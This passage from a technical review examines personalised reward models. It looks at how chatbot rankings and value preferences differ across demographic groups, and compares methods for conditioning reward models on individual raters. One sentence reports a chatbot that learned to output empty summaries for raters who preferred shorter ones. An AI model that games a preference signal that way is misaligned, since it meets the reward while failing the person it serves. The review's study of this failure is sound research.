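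Estimating every group's shifts separately would produce many large shifts by chance, so Prolific used partial pooling, in which all the shifts for one attribute share a scale learned from the data. Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), a plain-language account of an earlier round, compares this scale to a volume control. If age bands differ consistently across many chatbots, the scale for age goes up and allows larger shifts; otherwise it goes down and pulls them towards zero. Prolific then weighted the groups by their share of the census population to get an overall ranking.

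Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 chatbots. A chatbot's rank within an age band differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Age also divided people most in the earlier round, but ethnicity mattered more than politics in that round, so the order of those two is uncertain. Prolific said at the time that the group differences were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

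Differences in rank are hard to interpret because many of the lower-ranked chatbots are statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in skill can move one of them several places. Each stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per chatbot. A raw win rate from that many has a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points. Partial pooling makes the estimates steadier, but the paper doesn't report how far ranks would move if the group labels were shuffled at random, so readers can't tell how much of the 2.8 places is due to chance.

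The age differences may also partly reflect what people asked. Participants chose their own topics, and the statistical model does not adjust for topic. If older people asked more about health and one chatbot gave better health answers, that chatbot would rank higher among older people even if people of all ages would have preferred the same answers to the same questions.

### Ties and combinations of attributes

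Participants declared a tie in 10% of overall judgements but in 65% of judgements about trust, ethics and safety. Prolific suggests that the leading chatbots may be similarly safe, or that most conversations gave people nothing to judge safety by. Ties on the overall judgement rose with age, from 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. Ties on task performance rose from 32% to 39%, while ties on communication style stayed between 17% and 20% at every age. Older people seem to find the chatbots harder to tell apart on some criteria. The age difference in ties doesn't show which chatbot older people prefer, and knowing about it wouldn't improve a reward model's score on a test that leaves out ties.

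Prolific's model adds the shifts together, which assumes that age has the same effect whatever a person's politics. To test this assumption, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* compares the tie rate for each combination of two attributes with the rate expected from adding their separate effects. The differences, or interactions, accounted for 7% to 41% of the variance between combinations in the US and 29% to 50% in the UK.

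Those are shares of a small variance. The biggest interaction in the US was 2.0 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of 2.4 points for the smallest US combination (about 170 observations, with a tie rate near 11%). The biggest UK interaction was 8.5 points, for a combination of politics and ethnicity, but one such combination (Black supporters of Reform UK) had only 26 observations and a standard error of about 6 points. Chance could explain much of the variation in both countries. The test also measured only ties, so it can't show whether, for example, young conservatives and young liberals prefer different chatbots.

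### Five countries and two value dimensions

Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, also commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's adult population on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?", and chose one of four short answers to each. Participants read the prompts and answers in their country's main language, except in India, where half chose Hindi and half English.

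One of the four answers was the default from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The same model also wrote answers reflecting different values, and the researchers picked three of these by hand, one from each end of a value dimension and one from the middle. For 70% of the prompts, they used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the long-running international World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family and authority) to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. For example, someone struggling with a loss might get an answer about the support of their faith or one about giving themselves time to heal.

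Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 according to its position on the dimension, then averaged each person's scores. In every country, people clustered around the middle but spread widely, with a substantial share in each of the four possible combinations of values. The distributions were similar across countries. The same two dimensions do separate countries in the World Values Survey, whose questions cover God, abortion and national pride. Zhang and colleagues think their results may differ because their prompts were everyday and non-political.

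If the distributions overlap this much, knowing that someone is Brazilian barely helps predict whether they will prefer a traditional answer. A reward model given only the country would make nearly the same predictions as a pooled model, at least along these dimensions. The averages could still hide differences on particular prompts. For example, Indians might prefer more traditional answers than Italians about weddings but less traditional ones about careers, and these differences would cancel out. The participants also judged answers to other people's prompts, and they may apply different standards to answers to their own.

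The wide spread between individuals is less certain than the similarity between countries, because each person's score is based on very few choices, while country scores are averaged over 3,000 people. About 14 of the 20 prompts a person saw used one of the two dimensions, so each dimension had about seven if they were equally common. The main analysis excludes every choice of the default answer, which leaves on average about three choices per dimension for an American and four or five for an Indian. If everyone picked at random among the three remaining answers, scores averaged over three choices would still have a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the spread is noise.

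Countries differed most clearly in how often people chose the default answer: 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Even this 26-point gap might not change a prediction, because the default may still have been the most popular answer in India, where the other three averaged about 22% each.

### Country compared with other labels

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) describes a dispute among researchers over how much country matters to people's values. Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them. Akaliyski and colleagues replied in 2021 that nations shape values more than demographic differences within them do. Both can be right, because country could be the most informative single label and still leave most of the variation unexplained.

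*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) used World Values Survey data to measure how much the distribution of answers changes when one attribute changes. The measure, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.478 for country and between 0.214 and 0.288 for age, education, income and gender. Wightman and colleagues studied how closely the survey answers of 50,116 people in Europe and Israel matched those of ten language models. Country alone explained about as much of the variation between individuals as 15 socio-demographic attributes together, and combining country with those attributes explained considerably more than either did alone.

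*From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a study of attitudes to using AI for emotional support, found that country accounted for only 4% to 6% of the variance after adjusting for demographics. The remaining 94% to 96% is variation between people in the same country that their demographics don't explain, so these figures don't support the paper's conclusion that demographics matter more than country.

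These studies measure opinions, which may not carry over to choices between AI answers. In the YouGov survey, for example, dimensions that separate countries on questions about religion and abortion hardly separated them on everyday prompts.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyses the short "constitutions" that PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than other participants to ask for qualities such as friendliness and kindness. People with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness, and people from Germanic Europe were 21 points more likely to ask for prudence, which included admitting uncertainty.

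Those differences are big enough to matter, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale ran the regressions to generate hypotheses rather than test them, and their two human coders agreed only moderately on which values a statement contained. People also don't necessarily oppose the values they leave out, since someone who doesn't mention truthfulness in a few sentences presumably still wants true answers. The statements do show real conflict over whether AI should seem human. Of the 229 people who mentioned this, 131 wanted it and 76 rejected it.

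### From group averages to one person's choice

Even a large, reliable difference between groups' average ratings may be useless for training a reward model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports that Black participants rated AI answers as 58% more sensitive than white participants did, and that men rated them as 18% less toxic than women did. If a group gives every answer a higher score, the extra points cancel when the reward model compares two answers. Conditioning on group can help only if groups differ in which answer they prefer, which average ratings don't measure.

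Two groups could give the same average approval while preferring opposite answers, so similar average ratings don't rule out a gain from conditioning on group. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that age, sex, ethnicity, student status and employment had small effects on approval of AI answers about 20 political issues, almost always indistinguishable from zero. The issue, the wording of the question and whether the AI's stance matched the participant's own mattered more. A participant's position on the issue is also information about the rater, and here it was more informative than the demographic labels.

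HUMAINE measures which chatbot people prefer, but the differences in rank it finds between groups may translate into only small gains in predicting preferences. Suppose younger people choose chatbot A over chatbot B 60% of the time and older people do so 48% of the time. The two groups then rank the chatbots in opposite order. With equal numbers in each group, a prediction that ignores age is right 54% of the time and one that uses it is right 56% of the time. That two-point gain applies only to this pair of chatbots. A reward model also uses the answers themselves, which vary a lot even when they come from the same chatbot.

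The CoVal results also showed that a group's average is much easier to predict than one member's choice. Hitzig and colleagues found that the criteria matched individual choices just as weakly among 297 new participants in 31 countries who had not helped write or rate them.

A direct test on HUMAINE would be to fit Prolific's statistical model with and without the group shifts, then compare how well each version predicts the choices of people excluded from the fitting. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* doesn't report this comparison, but the released data would allow it.

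## Ways to give a reward model information about the rater

A conditioned reward model r(x, y, c) scores an answer y to a prompt x using c, which is what the developer knows about the rater, such as their age, a paragraph about their tastes, or a list of their earlier choices. This information has to change how the model weighs the content of an answer, because adding the same amount to all of a rater's scores would cancel out when two answers are compared, as a group's generally higher ratings do. Researchers have found several ways to make c interact with the answer, and these methods differ most in how they treat a new rater.

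### Text in the prompt

The simplest way is to describe the rater in words. An LLM judge reads the description along with the prompt and two answers, then predicts which answer the rater would pick. This takes no training and works for any new rater with a description.

If the description is a list of demographic labels, the judge has to infer what, say, a retired Italian man wants from a chatbot, and may rely on stereotypes. Fine-tuning a reward model on prompts that include the labels lets it learn how such people actually choose, but this requires many raters with each label. A profile in the rater's own words is more specific, though it covers only the tastes they know about and thought to mention. Past choices show what the rater picked but not the reason, so someone who chose a long, friendly answer could have liked its length or its friendliness.

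Ryan and colleagues designed SynthesizeMe for this last problem. It turns a rater's past choices, often only 5 to 15 of them, into a written persona and a few worked examples. The method puts each rater's pairs in order of time and uses the first half for training and the next fifth for validation. It then takes three steps:

1. **Reason about past choices.** A language model that knows nothing about the rater sees one of their earlier prompts with both answers. It explains which answer the rater might prefer and why, then makes a prediction. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong prediction. It does this ten times on random subsets of the training pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict the validation choices.
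2. **Write a persona.** The language model turns the surviving explanations and choices into a short description of the rater. Ryan and colleagues used an automatic optimiser to improve the instructions for this step on PRISM, and the improved instructions also worked on Chatbot Arena.
3. **Pick informative examples.** The method repeats the first step with the persona in the prompt, again ten times, and keeps the examples that best predict the validation choices.

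The result is a block of text that a developer can give directly to an LLM judge or include in the data for fine-tuning a reward model. Prompts written by one language model mostly worked with others too, so a developer could write them with one model and score answers with another.

The validation sets are so small that it is hard to tell a good set of explanations from a lucky one. The median PRISM rater has 22 pairs in PersonalRewardBench, which leaves about four for validation. If a set of explanations is useless and the model has to guess, it has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. With ten such sets, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 48%, assuming the trials are independent. The median Arena user has only one or two validation pairs, so at least one of ten useless sets would almost certainly get a perfect score by luck.

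A readable persona may still contain little that is specific to the rater. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare each persona with the PRISM rater's own description of what they wanted from a chatbot. For personas from their largest model, GPT-4o-mini found a strong match 56% of the time with the right rater and 46% to 47% of the time with a random one. Much of the text in these personas would apparently suit almost anybody.

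Another option is to train the model that writes the description. *RLPF* (2024) does this for summaries of users' past activity. There is no correct summary for the model to imitate, so it is rewarded for how well its summary helps predict things about the user. Users can read and correct the summary, which they can't do with a list of numbers. The method uses activity records rather than choices between AI answers, but the same training signal would apply to a reward model.

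### A learned vector for each rater

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, represent each rater by a vector, a list of numbers learned together with the model. They put the vector in front of the prompt as if it were a few extra words. Rater i's vector is e_i = e_0 + o_i, where e_0 is the vector for a generic rater and o_i is rater i's offset from it.

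Each comparison counts twice in training, once with the rater's own vector and once with the generic one. In the notation of a reward model, the loss is

α · L(e_i) + (1 − α) · L(e_0), with L(e) = −log sigmoid(r(x, y+, e) − r(x, y−, e)).

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and Li and colleagues mostly use 0.5. The first term fits the rater's own choices. The second fits the generic vector to everyone's choices, so it comes to represent the preferences a pooled model would learn. Suppose the model puts the chosen answer 2 points ahead with the rater's vector but half a point behind with the generic one. The two losses are 0.13 and 0.97, which average 0.55. Training on this choice also pushes the generic score gap up, but choices of the opposite answer by other raters push it down.

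Li and colleagues apply this loss to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the chatbot on preference data without building a separate reward model. Their version, P-DPO, takes the reward to be

r(x, y, e) = β · log[π(y | x, e) / π_0(y | x)].

Here π is the probability that the chatbot in training assigns to the answer, π_0 is its probability before training, and β controls how far the chatbot may move from its starting point. An answer therefore scores well if training has made it more likely.

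A new rater gets the generic vector, so the reward model isn't personalised to them until the developer trains their own vector. Li and colleagues also give the model text about the rater, which allows some personalisation for a new rater who has a written profile.

In a test with ten simulated customers, seven always preferred the longer of two summaries and three the shorter. The chatbot learned to write long summaries for the seven and to output nothing for the three. Li and colleagues count the empty output as correct, because no summary is shorter than an empty one. The result shows that the vectors captured the preference, but also that optimising for it can go wrong, since a person who picks the shorter of two summaries presumably still wants a summary.

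The vectors are also large relative to the data available. In that experiment, each vector took the space of ten tokens (word pieces), and the underlying language model, GPT-J, represents a token with 4,096 numbers. Each rater therefore needed about 41,000 numbers, but the median PRISM rater made 19 comparisons. To reduce this, Li and colleagues offer a second version, in which the model learns K shared vectors and each rater has only K weights for mixing them. Kirk and colleagues used this version for the personalised chatbots in *PRISM-X*, again with a generic vector for unseen raters.

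### A vector inferred from past choices

A second network can work out a new rater's vector without more training. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train such a network, called an encoder, in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. The encoder takes the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers from several of the rater's comparisons and returns a mean and a variance for each number in the rater's vector z. The reward model then combines the embedding of a new answer with a z drawn from that distribution to compute the reward r(x, y, z).

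Nobody observes z, so the ideal training objective would average over every possible value, which is too expensive to compute. Variational preference learning (VPL) minimises a tractable bound instead:

average over z of [−log sigmoid(r(x, y+, z) − r(x, y−, z))] + KL(q(z | past choices) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is the usual loss. In the second, q is the encoder's distribution for this rater, p is a standard bell curve, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart they are. This term discourages the encoder from giving each rater an isolated code. Bose and colleagues explain that the noise in z also makes the reward model learn to score answers across the whole range of vectors, so it is more likely to work for unseen raters.

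The variance measures how uncertain the encoder still is about z, so the system can choose the questions whose answers would reveal the most. It can skip questions that everyone answers alike, because they give no information about the rater. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way halved the number needed for the same performance.

Pairwise choices barely constrain the scale of rewards, and Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z produced rewards on vastly different scales. This is a problem for reinforcement learning because one rater's preferences can count for far more than another's. To fix this, they replace the raw score with the average probability that the answer beats other answers for the same z, which always lies between 0 and 1.

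The language-model tests were easier for the encoder than real chatbot use would be. Each simulated rater supplied two to eight choices from a fixed pool of questions (100 for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one), so the encoder could learn what a choice on each question revealed about the rater, whereas chatbot users all ask different things. Bose and colleagues also report that the vectors hardly changed when they gave the encoder more choices from a new rater, although the formatting bug in their code may have affected that comparison too.

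How z enters the model also matters. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) uses a simpler design, in which a linear function of z adjusts the scores of options A and B regardless of what the two answers say. If A and B only mark the order on the screen, such a model can learn that a rater tends to pick the first option but nothing about which answers they like.

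### Shared components with personal weights

Recommender systems have long assumed that people's tastes are different mixtures of a few common ingredients. LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, applies this to reward models. A shared network R gives each answer B scores instead of one, and rater i has B weights:

r_i(x, y) = w_i · R(x, y) = w_i1 R_1(x, y) + … + w_iB R_B(x, y).

Each rater's weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Suppose there are two components, thoroughness and brevity. Rater 1 has weights 0.8 and 0.2, and rater 2 has 0.2 and 0.8. In practice, training finds the components, and they need not match any quality that people have a word for.

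| Answer | Thoroughness | Brevity | Rater 1's score | Rater 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6 |

The two answers' scores differ by 1.2 for each rater, but in opposite directions, so the model predicts that rater 1 picks A 77% of the time and rater 2 picks B 77% of the time. With equal weights, both answers score 2, and the model predicts that each is picked 50% of the time.

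Bose and colleagues fit R and all the weights together with the usual loss, averaged within each rater first so that prolific raters don't dominate. For a new rater, they freeze R and fit only the weights. In the example, let w be the new rater's weight on thoroughness. The rater should prefer A to B if w is above 0.5. In another pair, the first answer leads by 1 on thoroughness and trails by 3 on brevity, so the rater should prefer it only if w is above 0.75. If the rater picks A and then the second answer of the other pair, w should be between 0.5 and 0.75, and the best estimate is the midpoint, 0.625. A real rater may choose inconsistently, though, and a real model has more than two components.

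Because the weights are non-negative, the model cannot represent a rater who prefers an answer that scores lower on every component. It can represent someone who dislikes thoroughness only if another component rewards the opposite.

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose the same formula but let weights be negative. They also train the whole network with rater labels, whereas Bose and colleagues learn a single linear layer on top of frozen embeddings. Fitting a new rater's weights is then ordinary logistic regression, which has no false optima where training could get stuck. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) arrive at much the same design and infer the weights from ten choices.

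It may be important to use rater labels during training. Barreto and colleagues simulated raters who liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Refitting only the last layer of a pooled model to each new rater did no better than leaving the pooled model unchanged. They conclude that a model that ignores raters doesn't learn the features on which raters differ. But the last layer has far more weights than the 32 in their own model, and they fitted it to only ten choices, so too little data could also explain the result.

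Barreto and colleagues also work out how many raters such a model needs. With m raters who make n judgements each, the gap between the loss on the training data and the loss in the whole population is, with high probability, at most roughly

√(2g · (V_within / n + V_between) / m).

Here V_within is how much the loss varies between one rater's judgements, V_between is how much the average loss varies between raters, and g depends on the confidence level. The formula leaves out smaller terms. Collecting more judgements per rater shrinks only the V_within term, so some error remains however many judgements each person makes. If the two variances are equal, 1,000 raters with ten judgements each give a bound about a third as large as 100 raters with 100 each.

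A dataset for conditioning needs many raters and enough judgements from each, because one judgement gives almost no information about a person's weights. Taken literally, the bound favours one judgement from each of as many people as possible, but it describes only how well the training loss represents the population.

*PAL* (2024) gives each rater an ideal point, the point in embedding space where their perfect answer would lie. The model learns a few prototype points, and each rater's ideal point is a weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. In one version, the reward is higher the closer an answer is to the ideal point. This suits raters who prefer a moderate amount of some quality, such as length. A rater who wants about 100 words can like a 110-word answer better than one of 20 or 300, while a model that puts a single weight on length must always favour longer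 answers or always favour shorter ones. In the other version, the ideal point depends on the prompt, and the reward is a product of the ideal point and the answer's embedding. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of LoRe's formula.

A new rater's ideal point starts at the average of the training raters' ideal points and moves away from it as the rater makes choices, but it always stays between the prototypes. Ryan and colleagues tested PAL with two prototypes, which puts every ideal point on the line between them. The model therefore has only one number to capture how a rater's taste differs from other people's.

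### Predicting from a set of choices and writing a rubric

Group preference optimisation (GPO) predicts a rater's choices from their past comparisons, without using a vector for the rater. It was originally a way to predict how a group would answer survey questions, and Ryan and colleagues adapted it to pairwise choices. A language model turns each comparison into an embedding. A small transformer then reads the rater's past comparisons with their outcomes and predicts the outcomes of new ones. It learns to do this from many other raters. The transformer receives no information about position, so the order of the past comparisons doesn't affect its predictions.

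VPL has to compress everything about the rater into z before it processes the new comparison, whereas GPO can use the past choices that seem most relevant to that comparison. A new rater only has to supply some choices. The drawback of this adaptation of GPO is that each input contains both answers, so the model outputs a choice instead of a score. To find the best of several answers, a developer would have to compare them in pairs, and the results could be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

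Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, train a reward model that writes its reasoning out. For each new prompt, the model reads three of the rater's past choices and any criteria the rater has stated. It then writes a persona for this situation and a rubric with weights, and scores each answer against the rubric. Training has three stages:

1. The model imitates examples of such reasoning by a stronger language model, OpenAI's o3, after a filter has removed poor ones.
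2. Reinforcement learning rewards it for scoring the chosen answer higher (1 point) and for covering the rater's stated criteria (up to half a point, from an LLM judge). The model doesn't see those criteria, so it learns to infer them from past choices.
3. The training data contain more and more difficult pairs, and only the correct outcome earns a reward.

The model can also use information from similar raters. It sorts raters into 50 clusters by the text of their inferred preferences. It then scores an answer several times for the rater and several times as if for their nearest neighbours, and adds the two averages, so the neighbours as a group count as much as the rater. Using some neighbours helped, but accuracy fell when Zhang, Lin and colleagues doubled the number from eight to 16.

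When one PRISM rater asked for music, the model wrote a rubric that gave 30 points out of 100 to helpfulness, 20 to accuracy, and 10 each to creativity and variety. When the same person asked whether people are responsible for immoral acts, the rubric gave 30 points to helpfulness, 25 to accuracy, and 15 to philosophical engagement. The rubrics are easy to check, and the rater could object to them. But the model wrote both, so the difference between them is a prediction of how this person's priorities shift, not evidence that they do.

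### Data, parameters and readability

| Method | What a new rater must supply | What the system keeps for each rater | Readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels or profile in the prompt | The text | The text | Yes |
| SynthesizeMe | At least five past choices | A persona and examples | Yes |
| P-DPO | Nothing, but the rater gets the generic vector | About 41,000 numbers in one experiment, or K weights | No |
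| VPL | Two to eight choices in the original tests | Past choices or the inferred vector | No |
| LoRe and reward features | Roughly 10 to 50 choices | One weight per component, usually a few dozen at most | Only if the components have a clear meaning |
| PAL | Nothing to start, then choices | One weight per prototype | Only if the prototypes do |
| GPO | Some past choices | Past choices | No |
| P-GenRM | Three past choices | Past choices and any stated criteria | Yes |

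The shared parts also vary in size. Bose and colleagues built LoRe, PAL and VPL on the same frozen embeddings. Their formulas give about 47,000 trainable parameters for LoRe and 2.4 million each for PAL and VPL, assuming ten components or prototypes and the 643 PRISM raters in their training data. A smaller model is less able to memorise individual raters, but even ten weights per rater are a lot to estimate in PRISM, where their split left fewer than four training comparisons per rater.

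Readable methods need more compute to run. LoRe needs only a few multiplications once it has an answer's embedding, while P-GenRM generates a page of text before it gives a score. This difference could matter in reinforcement learning, which scores very many answers.

The methods also differ in whether they assume a person's scoring is stable. LoRe gives each rater one set of weights for every situation, but its components can respond to the prompt. It can therefore represent someone who wants short answers at work and detailed ones at home, if the prompt reveals the setting and training finds a component that fits. SynthesizeMe, GPO and P-GenRM read the rater's history alongside each new prompt, so they can give more weight to the rater's choices from similar situations, if there are any.

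## Prediction tests with demographic labels

Demographic labels are the easiest information about a rater for a developer to collect and put in a prompt, because a short form covers age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics. Only a few experiments have tested whether these labels help predict which AI answer a rater will choose. Most of the evidence comes from older research on a related task, predicting how offensive a particular person will find a text, and the results conflict.

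### Choices between AI answers

Ryan and colleagues used Llama models of three sizes as LLM judges on the PRISM part of PersonalRewardBench. Each judge predicted each rater's choices once from the prompt and answers alone and once with the rater's demographic details added.

| Size of judge | Accuracy without demographics | Accuracy with demographics | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 51.65% | 54.95% | +3.30 |
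| 8 billion | 52.80% | 54.06% | +1.26 |
| 70 billion | 54.35% | 53.89% | −0.46 |

Each accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 points either side. If the two accuracies in each row were independent, they would need to differ by about 1.8 points to rule out chance, and only the smallest model's do. Even that gain might come from the change in instructions rather than the demographic information, because Ryan and colleagues took the prompt for the demographic condition from an earlier study. That model started barely above 50%, and better instructions might have helped it whatever profile it received. Giving it the same instructions with a random rater's profile would have separated the two effects.

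Zhang, Lin and colleagues, who built P-GenRM, repeated the test with 8B and 70B judges. When the judges reasoned step by step, demographics added 0.4 points to the 8B judge's accuracy and 0.1 points to the 70B judge's, both less than the standard errors. They also gave OpenAI's o3 nine attributes, including religion and marital status, on a sample of the PRISM data, and its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 63.3%. The raters' own statements of how an AI should behave raised it to 64.2%.

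None of these judges had trained on PRISM. The pooled reward models that Ryan and colleagues trained scored 7 to 10 points higher on the same pairs than the judges given demographics. Any information about PRISM's raters can help a judge more when it hasn't been trained on their general preferences. Neither team added the demographic labels to a pooled reward model, which would be the fair test of whether the labels are worth collecting.

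The profiles also contain very little information to predict from. Kirk and colleagues, who later had real users judge chatbots personalised with such profiles, describe a retired man aged 55 to 64 who has a vocational education, has never married and is a native English speaker. He wrote that people are stronger when they work together, which nobody could have guessed from the profile.

### Three tests on the same toxicity ratings

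In research on offensive text, raters usually rate one text at a time on a scale. If a group gives higher ratings overall, that tendency helps predict its ratings of single texts, but not which of two answers its members will prefer. A gain on this task may therefore not carry over to predicting which AI answers people prefer.

Three teams reached different conclusions from the same dataset, so a difference in task can't explain their disagreement. In the dataset, 17,280 Americans rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan for toxicity, typically about 20 comments each.

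Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, trained a language model to predict each rating on a scale from 0 to 4. When the model was given only the text, its predictions were off by 0.88 on average. Adding either the rater's demographics or their answers to a survey about their online experiences cut the error to 0.79, and adding both cut it to 0.69. Among models given a single piece of information about the rater, the best used their opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem.

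No single demographic attribute beat the text alone. The race-only model matched its error of 0.88, while the models given only gender, education or politics had errors of about 1.0. Useless information shouldn't raise the error that much. The gender-only and LGBT-only models also had identical errors on all three of the paper's measures, so some training runs may have failed. If a failed run can raise the error by 0.12, confirming the 0.09 gain from full demographics requires repeated runs.

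Orlikowski and colleagues found no gain from demographics, but their baseline already had a separate output layer for each rater, trained on an average of about 17 of that rater's own judgements. The layers for demographic groups could help only by adding information that those judgements didn't contain.

Even where the group layers seemed to help, they worked just as well with randomly shuffled groups. For raters aged 18 to 24, the F1 score rose from 59.4 to 60.4 with the real age groups and to 60.5 with random ones.

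Orlikowski and colleagues relate this result to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring what an individual does from the average of their group. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men call a comment toxic. Predicting "toxic" for every woman would still be wrong for 40% of them. A few of a woman's past ratings may show whether she is strict or lenient, and knowing her gender then adds little. The experiment used one attribute at a time, though, and combinations might be more informative. It also used comments on many subjects, and groups may differ most over comments about themselves.

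Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) argue in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* that the separate output layers caused the null result, because 20 or fewer judgements are too few to train an output layer. They instead trained a single network on each rater's full combination of attributes, using the same toxicity data and a hate speech dataset. Training moves two raters' vectors closer together when the raters give a text the same label and further apart when they disagree.

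In the main results, this method scored far higher than a model given only the text, but most of that advantage disappears when a different language model encodes the text. The scores below are F1 out of 100.

| Text encoder | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with demographics | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT (main results) | 41.5 | 72.5 | 48.6 | 64.5 |
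| BERT | 69.8 | 70.8 | 59.3 | 62.9 |
| RoBERTa | 70.2 | 71.0 | 61.3 | 64.5 |

The text-only model in the first row did little better than guessing. Its hate speech predictions were right 43.8% of the time, and 42.6% of all test labels were hate speech. With the other two encoders, the gain on hate speech drops from 31 points to about one. The gain on toxicity is still three to four points, but a rule that calls every comment toxic would score about 62, not far below the best model's score.

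The text-only model also learned from each text's majority label, while the demographic models learned from individual judgements, so some of the remaining gain may come from that difference. The comparison lacks a text-only model trained on individual judgements, which would be the equivalent of a pooled reward model. The baseline in Fleisig and colleagues' experiment learned from average rather than individual ratings, but this matters less because, under a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the same for five separate ratings as for their average.

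Differences in the baseline therefore explain much of the disagreement between these results. Demographics seem to help somewhat when a model has no other information about the rater, and to add nothing detectable when it has some of the rater's judgements. The number of attributes may also matter, since the two positive results used full profiles and the null result used single attributes. But a full profile can improve predictions without giving the model any information about groups.

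### Group membership or a fingerprint

The two positive results come from tests on new texts, but most of the raters were also in the training data, so the models may simply have identified individual raters by their profiles. In Fleisig and colleagues' data, fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one rater.

When they added an ID number for each rater, the error rose from 0.88 to 0.92, which seems to count against this explanation. But a language model may not learn much from an arbitrary number that it sees about 20 times. On the same dataset, an earlier system by Gordon and colleagues, designed to learn a representation of each rater, had an error of 0.81 with demographics and 0.61 with demographics and IDs, so identity was clearly informative for a model that could use it.

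*Beyond Demographics* tested the explanation directly on 147,297 judgements from 2,614 US raters, who had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. It used Llama 3 8B with the kind of output layer that reward models have, and repeated every run with 30 random seeds.

Giving the model each rater's age, gender, race and education improved predictions on all five tasks when the test contained new texts judged by raters seen in training. Rater ID numbers improved them much more, and adding the four attributes to the ID made no substantial difference. When the raters were new, neither the attributes nor the IDs gave more than a negligible gain over the text alone. IDs the model has never seen cannot help, but if it had learned how, say, older women with degrees tend to judge, the attributes should have helped with new raters too.

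The data may have contained too few people to learn such patterns. The offensiveness task had 262 raters and the safety task, which uses DICES, had 104, while the four attributes have hundreds of possible combinations. The bound that Barreto and colleagues derived implies that more judgements from the same people can't make up for having too few people. The sentiment task had 1,481 raters, but the original study recruited only people over 50, which left little variation in age.

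Fingerprints are of little use to a chatbot developer. The developer can look up the account of a user who has already judged some answers, and a new user has no earlier judgments for a fingerprint to match. So when a developer asks new users for their demographics, the relevant results are those for unseen raters. The LLM judges on PRISM had not trained on any of its raters' choices, so fingerprints can't explain the judges' small gains.

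### Why the gains for individuals are so small

In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain the conflicting findings by evaluating the same predictions at different levels. They used DICES and two other datasets to prompt nine language models and train four.

Adding demographic labels hardly changed how well the models predicted individual judgements. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on "offensive" and "not offensive" judgements, went from 58.7% to 58.9% for the prompted models and from 58.3% to 58.0% for the trained ones. The labels did improve predictions of a group's average judgement. Mean squared error fell from 0.263 to 0.230 for the prompted models and from 0.198 to 0.179 for the trained ones. The prompted models improved more when predicting the average of all raters, with their error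 falling from 0.191 to 0.132.

Wang and colleagues point out that personal quirks cancel out in an average. For the average of n raters,

expected squared error = the model's error about the true average + σ²/n,

where σ² is the variance of the quirks that demographics can't predict. Suppose σ² is 0.2 and demographics halve the model's own error from 0.02 to 0.01. For one rater the total falls from 0.22 to 0.21, which is easy to miss. For the average of 50 raters it falls from 0.024 to 0.014. The model has learned the same amount in both cases, but a chatbot that serves one person gets only the first improvement.

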